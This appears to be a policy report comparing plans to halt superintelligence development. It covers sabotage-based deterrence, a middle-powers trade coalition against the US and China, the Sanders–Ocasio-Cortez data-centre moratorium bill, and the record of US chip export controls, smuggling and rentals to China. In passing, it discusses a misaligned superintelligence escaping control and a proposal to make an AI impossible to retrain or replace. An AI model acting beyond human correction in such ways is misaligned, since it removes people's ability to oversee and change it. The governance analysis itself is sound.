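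A related RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes that the United States make its AI industry and the rest of the country resilient enough to cope if a rival reaches human-level AI first. The United States would then not have to win the race or restrict its pace. Mueller also worked on the 2025 commentary.

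Resilience would make a halt harder to enforce, because dispersed and well-defended data centres would be harder for inspectors to find and for a coalition to stop. It also assumes that a country can survive somebody else's ASI. That is plausible if the danger is a foreign government with better technology, but MIRI expects a misaligned ASI to kill everyone, however well prepared they are.

### From a standoff to an agreed halt

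In May 2025 Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one of them, "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other's AI development by sabotaging it or threatening to, and the threat alone might be enough to slow it. Barnett and Scher note the similarity to MAIM but treat this scenario as a possible future that needs more study. They prefer a future in which governments first build the means to restrict AI development everywhere and then agree to a halt.

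A standoff could help bring about a voluntary halt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would reject one unless they could detect and stop cheating, and that the tools of deterrence would let them do both. A government that knew its project was vulnerable to sabotage would also give up less by joining an agreement, since it might lose the project anyway. It could trade an uncertain chance of dominance for inspections that applied equally to its rival.

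Abecassis considers this argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or sites outside the AI industry, but he considers this close to blackmail and expects governments to resist it.

His alternative is to move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or building very large data centres. These activities are easier to observe than a model's abilities, and a rival would have years to respond. But states would lose or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. If both superpowers accepted such a line, the result would be close to MIRI's draft agreement.

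Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will buy time, after which states might build superintelligence slowly, under multilateral supervision, and share the benefits by agreement. MIRI would allow this only after a long halt, when scientists knew how to do it safely. A standoff could serve either purpose, but rivals who disagree about its purpose may also disagree about when to relax it.

Only a government that can seriously disrupt a foreign AI project has much influence in a standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Most countries could neither disrupt those projects nor steal the models, and would have to find some other way to influence Washington and Beijing.

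## The middle powers' agreement: pressure on the United States and China from outside

Few governments could sabotage an American or Chinese AI project, but several have companies that make parts every such project needs. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti, 2025) proposes that middle powers jointly use their trade to force a halt. This is the coalition agreement that Miotti co-wrote after his milder 2023 treaty. It treats the United States and China as the likely holdouts and would start without either.

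### The Vassal's Wager

The proposal builds on the same team's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), about what happens if governments do not agree to stop. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, the team expects the superpowers to race towards an intelligence recursion, after which the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader might then permanently dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI, unless a rival, seeing that it was losing, attacked first and started a major war.

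Middle powers have little influence over frontier AI development because they host no frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that they therefore cannot regulate models where companies create them, although their markets give them some say over how companies deploy them. Amadori and colleagues also considered nuclear threats, since some middle powers have significant arsenals, but concluded that the resulting deterrence would be "exceedingly shaky" because the red line would be vague and a government cannot carry out a nuclear threat in small steps.

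Weaker states in past conflicts have often allied with a great power and hoped that it would win. The team calls this strategy the Vassal's Wager. In an ASI race, the patron would have to build ASI first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rival. It would then have to respect its ally's independence, even though the ally could no longer make it do so. As an illustration, if a government gives its patron an even chance of building ASI first and puts each of the other three conditions at 80%, its chance of coming out safe and independent is about one in four.

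Many governments might still bet on one superpower. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes one version of this bet as a policy option, in which a state commits fully to one superpower's AI ecosystem and receives guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Those benefits arrive immediately. A government also has to compare the bet with joining a coalition that might anger the government's patron and then fail, not just with a successful halt. The case for a coalition is strongest for a government that expects to lose its independence whichever superpower wins.

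### How the agreement would work

Members would accept limits and inspections designed to prevent anyone from building ASI. As an example, Amadori and colleagues cite Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which cover training, chips and research. The middle powers' agreement adds a way to press other countries to accept the same rules when few have done so.

The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without taking on the agreement's burdens or provoking a superpower, and each signature would show other governments that they would not be acting alone. Amadori and colleagues chose 20% because they think it is high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one.

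The design of such a threshold can determine whether a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, so any one of them can block it, and it is still not in force. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 parties that together produced 55% of emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption, though it had American and Chinese support. Like the Paris agreement, the middle powers' agreement does not formally require any particular country to join.

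Once the agreement was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. MIRI proposes much the same restrictions on non-members, but its coalition would include the United States and China. Under the middle powers' agreement, the restrictions would apply to those two countries, which buy most of the hardware and sell most of the services.

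The agreement would also define red lines for dangerous AI research and development, with a further penalty for crossing each one. A country outside the agreement that crossed one after another would move up the scale of penalties described earlier, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. This would give a rival many more chances to back down before anyone damaged its property than the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which goes straight from spying to sabotage.

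All members would impose each penalty together, so an outsider could predict the response and would have to spread any retaliation over the whole coalition. If the Netherlands alone refused to sell lithography machines to American buyers, the United States could direct all its retaliation at one small country.

As a last resort, members would recognise the most extreme AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and could claim a right of self-defence against it. This claim would face the same legal difficulties as MIRI's Article XII. The right would also be much harder to use than the one in MIRI's draft, because two of the coalition's likely targets are among the strongest military powers in the world, whereas in MIRI's draft the strongest powers are expected to do the enforcing.

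Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow because each new member makes staying out more damaging. They hope the superpowers will eventually join too, since each could badly damage the other by joining first. If China joined, for example, it would bring its inspectors and trade to a coalition that was embargoing the United States, leaving the United States almost alone. Joining first should appeal most to the superpower that expects to lose the race, because it would be giving up less. But it would also have to stop its own work and trust the coalition to keep up the pressure on its rival.

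### A coalition that would meet the thresholds

The European Union, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea could bring the agreement into force. The table gives approximate shares for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Member | World GDP | World population | Main contribution to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% | Lithography machines, optics |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% | Wafers, chemicals, production equipment |
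| India | 3.5% | 17.8% | Little that others could not replace |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 0.8% | Processor designs |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% | High-bandwidth memory |
| Total | 30.2% | 26.2% | |

The EU accounts for most of the GDP and India for most of the population. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* notes that the EU's economy is larger than China's at current prices. Taipei Times (2026) ranks India and Japan as the world's fourth- and fifth-largest economies. Together, the EU and India have about 21.5% of world GDP and 23.3% of world population, so they would pass both thresholds without any other members.

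Rich countries could easily meet the GDP requirement. Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* presents a plan by Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, for a group of democracies with around 30% of world GDP. But rich countries don't have enough people. If Canada replaced India in the table, the coalition would have about 29% of world GDP but only 9% of the population. It would have to recruit Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil to reach 21% of the population. India would therefore have a lot of bargaining power, even though it contributes almost nothing to the chip supply.

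The EU would be a difficult member, because its governments must agree unanimously on sanctions. Asialink lists this requirement, among other things, as something Europe would have to abandon to lead an alliance of middle powers. If some EU countries refused, Germany, France and the Netherlands could join the four non-EU states, and the coalition would still have about 20.5% of world GDP. But the EU sets trade policy for all its members, so those three could not simply ban imports of American AI services. National export controls would be easier, and the Dutch government has already used them on some chip-making machines.

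### What the coalition could withhold

Withholding South Korean memory chips would be the fastest way to apply pressure. SK Hynix and Samsung sell most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers need a new supply for every AI chip they make. Micron, the American supplier, makes much of its advanced memory in Japan and Taiwan, so Japan could interrupt part of the remaining supply too.

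Withholding Dutch lithography machines would take longer to have an effect. TSMC could keep using the ones it owns until they needed parts or repairs, and at first would mainly lose the ability to expand. The effect of withholding Japanese chemicals and wafers would come somewhere in between, since chipmakers use them up but can keep stocks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also lists optics, measuring instruments and production equipment among the inputs that American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

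Taiwan's absence from the table is a serious problem, because memory from South Korea goes to Taiwan, where TSMC assembles most of the finished chips, mainly for American customers. If Taiwan stayed out, the coalition would have to cut off TSMC or get it to promise not to supply the United States. Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it has more reason than almost anyone to refuse.

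Even if the coalition solved that problem, it would slow the superpowers but not stop them. On the trend described earlier, chip sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. If total computing power in use grows at the same rate, a superpower that could get no new chips would have 40% of its expected computing power after one year and 16% after two. But if algorithms kept improving at their historical threefold rate, its effective capacity would still triple every year, compared with 7.5-fold growth if the chips kept coming. The embargoed country would need about 22 months to make the gains it had expected in 12. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

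The embargo would weaken as the superpowers learned to make the missing parts. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concedes that although Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's programme, the superpower would probably have its own supply chain within "a handful of years". The coalition would have to persuade the superpower to join before then.

The export controls would hurt China less than the United States. China already cannot buy the best lithography machines, and its own manufacturers supply part of what it needs. American officials could easily present the agreement as a gift to Beijing. To put equal pressure on China, the coalition would have to move quickly to broader sanctions on Chinese goods, which would also hurt European and Asian consumers. China has already shown that it can retaliate against chip controls by restricting exports of rare-earth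 metals.

### Whether the members would stay together

One reader in an online discussion of the proposal thought that Washington would deal with the members separately. The coalition may impose its penalties jointly, but the United States would not have to treat every member alike in response. It could offer South Korea a generous deal and threaten the Netherlands, and the first government to leave would get the best terms.

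A co-author of the proposal accepted that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. Very heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would make governments more hesitant to sign, particularly those with the most valuable chip industries, which would come under the most American pressure. The co-author's other answer was that a country's leaders must really believe in the danger. If they thought that even the best outcome of a race to ASI was the end of their state's independence, they would be hard to buy off.

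The activation threshold makes the coalition more vulnerable to this tactic because it is based on population and GDP, not control of chips. If South Korea left the coalition in the table, the remaining members would still have 28.6% of world GDP and the agreement would stay in force, but they would lose control of high-bandwidth memory. Washington would only have to win over two or three governments. Also requiring members to control a minimum share of certain chip inputs would prevent the agreement from taking effect without real leverage, but it would give the countries that control those inputs something close to a veto.

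The United States has many ways to threaten the middle powers. Brookings expects an American reaction even to a modest coalition that builds AI for hospitals, railways and power grids. Washington could attach conditions to the sale of advanced chips, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage participation, or restrict semiconductor imports under a national security law. Its export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. ASML, for example, depends on the United States because it produces the light source for its most advanced machines in California.

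Members would also give up services they rely on. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings presents the episode as a warning about dependence, and it supports the argument that middle powers are already vulnerable to decisions made in Washington. It also shows how quickly the United States could punish them. Even Noetra, Japan's project to build its own AI models for industry, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the US company NVIDIA.

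Dependence on American military protection is probably the largest obstacle. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most EU countries, and it keeps troops in many of them. A South Korean president would have to weigh a possible danger from ASI against a familiar one from North Korea. The author who replied online suggested that economic measures might slow the superpowers enough for middle powers to build their own military deterrent. That could take many years, and members would have to be willing to defy Washington from the start. Another reader thought that some governments would prefer to acquire weapons of mass destruction, because these might be cheaper than an AI industry and would not require giving up sovereignty to a coalition.

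Japan, South Korea and the EU, all potential members of the agreement, have signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that had 24 signatories by September 2026. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department would tell signatories that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, but it could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If this became American policy, a government would probably have to leave Pax Silica before joining an agreement aimed at the United States.

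Middle powers are enthusiastic about cooperating, but mostly for reasons other than halting AI development. Emerson's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026) discusses the January 2026 Davos speech in which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on democratic middle powers to resist the breakdown of the world order together. Brookings wants such countries to pool their money and data to build more AI. It advises them not to use their position in the chip supply chain to exert pressure, since that would provoke the confrontation they should be avoiding. IEP Bocconi's *Europe as Central Power* similarly urges the EU not to use its economic weight as the superpowers use theirs. Amadori and colleagues could build on the same alliances, but they would have to persuade the members to adopt a quite different goal.

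### Whether a superpower would give in

The same reader doubted that economic pressure would work, even if the coalition held together, on a government that expected ASI in two to five years, since it would accept enormous costs for a chance at decisive advantage. A rough calculation supports this. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's GDP. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions a scenario in which superintelligence raises that share to 99%, which would roughly quadruple the American economy even if world output stayed the same. If an embargo cost the United States 10% of its GDP for three years, the expected gain from a one-in-ten chance of that outcome would make up for the loss in about a year.

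These numbers are illustrative and leave out the risk of catastrophe. In the two-state game from the start of the report, if a lead is worth 100 and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, building while its rival halts is worth 98 to a government, so the penalty would have to exceed 98 to stop it. If the government put the risk at 60%, building would still be worth 40. But if it also counted extinction as a loss of 1,000, it would halt at any risk above 10%, even without sanctions. The coalition might therefore achieve more by changing a superpower's opinion about the danger than by imposing harsher sanctions.

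Amadori and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that even full isolation may fail once a superpower believes ASI is within reach, and that members might then need more extreme measures. This is why they include the right of self-defence. The author who replied online would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties.

The agreement would work best years before anyone was close to ASI, when a superpower would have less to gain from racing and the embargo would have time to hurt. But the middle powers' governments would also have less reason for alarm then, and might not want to risk their relations with Washington over a distant danger. If they waited, they would lose influence as superpower companies automated more of their economies, a problem that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also identifies.

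Franklin (2026) suggests a gentler approach. Franklin argues that China may take European governments more seriously as independent voices on AI safety because Europe and the United States have grown apart. These governments could seek agreement with Beijing on matters such as responding to AI incidents, and require any company that wants to operate in their markets to follow safety rules. Franklin admits that Washington is the weak point of this plan and hopes that a later administration will join once other major countries have agreed. The plan would burden middle powers much less than an embargo, but both superpowers could continue towards ASI in the meantime.

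### Bargaining with Washington instead

Forethought advises middle powers to use the same leverage instead to secure commercial and military access to the best American AI models. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks it would be very hard for a middle power to catch up. But the United States also needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so Forethought says middle powers should give that help and insist on access in return.

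To strengthen their position, middle powers could host secure data centres for American AI companies, invest in those companies, and use their models so widely that cutting off access would be expensive. They should also be prepared to threaten to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if the United States refused them access to its models and China offered access to its own. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

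Later, the middle powers could demand kill switches on American data centres. If the United States built superintelligence and then broke the deal, its allies could destroy the data centres running it. MIRI considered a similar safeguard for its own agreement, and Washington would have just as much reason to resist this one.

The second half of the plan covers what to do if the United States becomes dominant anyway. Forethought would have middle powers ask for a pause first, but it expects the United States might refuse, because a pause means giving up a great deal if there is little risk of losing control of AI. It would then have them demand that the superintelligence refuse to attack or dominate other countries. Americans could still become as rich as they liked. But to make the promise binding, the United States would have to give AI so much power that no future government could reverse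 the decision. Outsiders would also have to verify that humans could never retrain or replace the system. Forethought compares this to working out "who would win this civil war", and admits that Americans might consider the idea insane.

Each early step of the bargaining plan offers something to Washington, so a government could begin without a crisis. But the plan would also speed up the race, because allies would supply more chips and data centres to the leading developers and might threaten to help their Chinese rivals. If the main danger is American domination, that may be an acceptable trade-off for access and protection. If nobody can control superintelligence, a faster race would bring the catastrophe closer, and access to American models would be worthless afterwards.

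In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) show even less interest in stopping the race, and recommend that middle powers compete to adapt frontier AI to their economies and governments. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht adds that they should secure supplies from several foreign providers and build less advanced models of their own. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, he also thinks it is counterproductive for middle powers to try to restrain frontier developers through domestic regulation. That criticism applies less to Amadori and colleagues' plan, which relies on control over chip supplies and on many countries acting together.

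A middle power could begin by bargaining and keep the option of a coalition open. Forethought lists pressure for a pause among the benefits of stronger middle powers, but some of its recommendations would make that option harder to use. A country with its pension funds invested in American AI companies and its hospitals running on their models would lose a great deal in an embargo on the United States. If it hosted the companies' data centres, it could switch them off, though the companies could respond by keeping their most advanced work in the United States.

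## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill and what chip export bans have done so far

The treaty and coalition plans need several governments to act together, but the fifth halt plan needs only the US Congress and a president willing to sign. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed safeguards. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to every country without comparable laws.

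Nobody has tried an export ban that broad, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. China's experience over those four years is the best available evidence on how a large state copes with losing access to foreign AI hardware.

### What the bill would stop

Under the bill, a site is an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has equipment typical of AI work, meaning liquid cooling or racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. If the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site from that day.

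The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met a list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share the industry's gains with workers. They would also have to let local communities reject new data centres, and ensure that any built create union jobs and do not raise household electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies.

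Most of these conditions have little to do with ASI, although the bill's findings quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The bill also doesn't limit training, so companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and better algorithms would let them train more capable ones on the same chips. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water use, noise and wages, but not on the models trained there.

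### The export clause

The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to the safeguards. The ban would also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

Probably no country would qualify for American AI chips on the first day. A government would need rules on product approval, job losses, electricity prices, subsidies and union labour, and the United States does not have these laws either. The Secretary would have to compare foreign laws with a description of American laws that Congress had not yet written. The clause has no grace period or exemption for allies, so Britain, Japan, South Korea and the European Union would lose access to the chips on the same day as China.

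The test is odd for a halt plan because it depends on whether a country has safeguards, not whether it has stopped building. A country that passed comparable laws could go on building data centres with American chips while American companies were still forbidden to build any. The clause also has no end date, so it would outlast the domestic moratorium. It probably does not cover chipmaking machines, because they are not used in data centres, whereas MIRI would guard them more strictly than the chips.

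Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the export ban would "stop a global race" to build dangerous AI. A domestic moratorium alone would encourage American companies to ship their chips to Canada or the Gulf and build data centers there instead, and the ban would at least prevent that. It would also leave most countries with very few new AI chips, because American companies design most of the chips.

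China is the exception, since it makes some of its own chips. The bill's findings name Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as industry leaders open to a pause or slowdown, but both made their support conditional on other countries doing the same. The bill gives them no assurance that China would, because it doesn't provide for inspections abroad, sanctions or negotiations.

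American allies would have reason to resent the ban and could retaliate. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory chips, as the middle powers' agreement proposes, but their aim would be to regain access to American chips. Some countries might turn to Huawei, but it makes too few chips to replace American suppliers, and Washington has tried to prevent this. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules.

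The bill has made little progress. In May, BillTrack50 (2026) listed Sanders as the bill's only Senate sponsor and showed it before the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee. The House version was introduced on 24 June and went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still listed it as pending at the end of August. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

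### Four years of controls on China

The Commerce Department, which would run the ban, already runs the chip export controls on China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on licences. The table lists the main changes to these controls, most of which appear in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
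| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips and chip-making technology to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits catch chips designed to fall just below the first ones, and cover Chinese companies' offices abroad |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory is added |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence rule. The Trump administration decides in May not to enforce it |
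| April 2025 | Sales of NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip made for China, stop. They may resume three months later |
| September 2025 | Controls extend to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Washington suspends this rule in November for a year |
| January 2026 | The more powerful H200 becomes eligible for licences, case by case |
| November 2026 | Licences become necessary for large data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

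Regulators often tightened the rules after companies had found a way around them. NVIDIA met the 2022 limits by making the H800, a slightly weaker version of the H100, for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The 2023 rule banned the H800, so NVIDIA designed the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again within three months, according to Becher (2025), *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

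In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes the decision partly to a worry that strict bans were pushing China to develop its own chips faster. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January rule limited shipments to China to half the number that went to American customers, required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25% tariff.

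Companies asked to ship 3.4 million such chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to licence data in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that 272,000 of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

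Few of the chips arrived, and this was largely China's choice. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that in May 2026 ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none, because the Chinese government had advised them against it. Officials wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and they feared that the American ones contained hidden vulnerabilities. Later that year NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, but Financial Express reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November NVIDIA said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

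This complicates the assumption behind export bans that the target wants the goods. A government that expects another cutoff may refuse foreign chips it could buy, to guarantee its own manufacturers a market. A halt coalition that offered chips as a reward for joining could meet the same distrust if its members had changed their rules as often as Washington has.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese users also obtained unlicensed chips. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought around 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in total through the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power.

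These estimates come from models, but indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics also suggest a large leak. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Direct evidence of individual deals is much scarcer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought.

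Prosecutors have described much larger schemes. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. American officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed sent around $12 billion of NVIDIA processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. At about $31,000 for an H100, that would buy about 380,000 chips. No court has tested the allegation, but if it is accurate, a single customer accounted for a large part of the trade. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government blacklisted the company in November 2026.

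Chinese companies found it easier to rent chips abroad than to smuggle them in, and for several years renting looked legal. The 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't expressly mention data centres abroad that owned the chips and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department now considers such rentals to have been illegal since 2023.

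The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is high for a halt plan, since MIRI would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s and 750 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

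According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling and failed to stop rentals. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the Sanders bill, which would put the same department in charge of a ban on sales to most of the world.

NVIDIA will now require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run software that reports where their chips are, and it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The software resembles the location checks that Aguirre wants to build into chips, but it covers only a little over 100,000 processors so far, and NVIDIA has opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

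### What China can make

The controls have made Chinese companies use more domestic chips, but those chips have been scarce. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally imported about a million NVIDIA chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of the NVIDIA chips were H20s and H800s, weaker models made to satisfy the export rules, but large Chinese companies kept ordering them.

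ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. In October 2023, the United States extended its controls on other equipment to cover production of certain chips below 16 nanometres, which brought them closer to Dutch and Japanese limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). SMIC makes Huawei's chips on older lithography machines by exposing the same layer of silicon several times, which is slower and ruins more chips than using extreme ultraviolet machines.

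China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will have spent more than a decade without these machines before making advanced chips on its own. That is a long delay for a technology in which a few months matter, although SMIC has supplied Huawei with chips throughout.

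Memory may be a tighter limit in the short run. Every Ascend chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which the 2024 controls restrict, and China's CXMT is only beginning to make it. An exporter that withheld memory and chipmaking machines but not finished chips would therefore leave the largest gap open, and the United States has at times done roughly this.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

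If the controls worked as intended, Chinese models should be further behind American ones than they would otherwise be. Epoch AI estimated around the end of 2025 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Chinese companies have therefore stayed behind through three years of controls, but American companies have not gained a decisive lead. It is hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused, because Chinese companies were already behind when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and they bought large numbers of legal chips after that. Some evidence suggests that shortages hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

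Scarcity also gave Chinese developers a reason to train more efficiently, and DeepSeek published many of its methods. This makes it harder for an exporter to stay ahead of its rival, which now needs fewer chips, but it is a bigger problem for a halt coalition because the published methods reduce the number of chips that anyone needs.

Another part of Chinese progress may come from copying. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Export controls on chips don't prevent this, but a halt might limit it. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy, and their progress might slow more than the past gap suggests.

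### Rare earths and the truce

China has also retaliated with an export ban of its own. In December 2024, a day after the United States extended its controls to memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

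China's controls on rare earths had a much greater effect. These metals are used in many electronic products and in the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, mainly in response to President Trump's tariffs rather than the chip controls. Within weeks, American car manufacturers had shortages, and analysts quoted in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026) think this helped bring Trump to the negotiating table.

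The next round was more closely connected to technology. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes this as an attempt to close a loophole. In October China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

The two presidents settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule for the same period. The United States also dropped the threatened tariff and halved an existing one, while China promised to buy soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) lists these terms and adds that Beijing would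 let the Chinese factories of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia resume shipments. The dispute had drawn in a European company, and any smaller member of a coalition would run the same risk.

The governments did not resolve their disagreement. The White House said that China's new licences would effectively remove the April controls as well, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported that China had kept them in place. A year later American officials were still complaining about the supply of Chinese minerals. Washington also kept its original chip controls and gave up only the latest extension of them. About six weeks after the meeting it decided to allow H200 sales, although it is not clear that the truce was the reason.

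NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes the truce as a tacit exchange in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. The new rule on rented chips tested that truce in November 2026. The Chinese government said the rule broke an understanding between the presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. But a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. Its pause in rare-earth controls runs until 10 January 2027.

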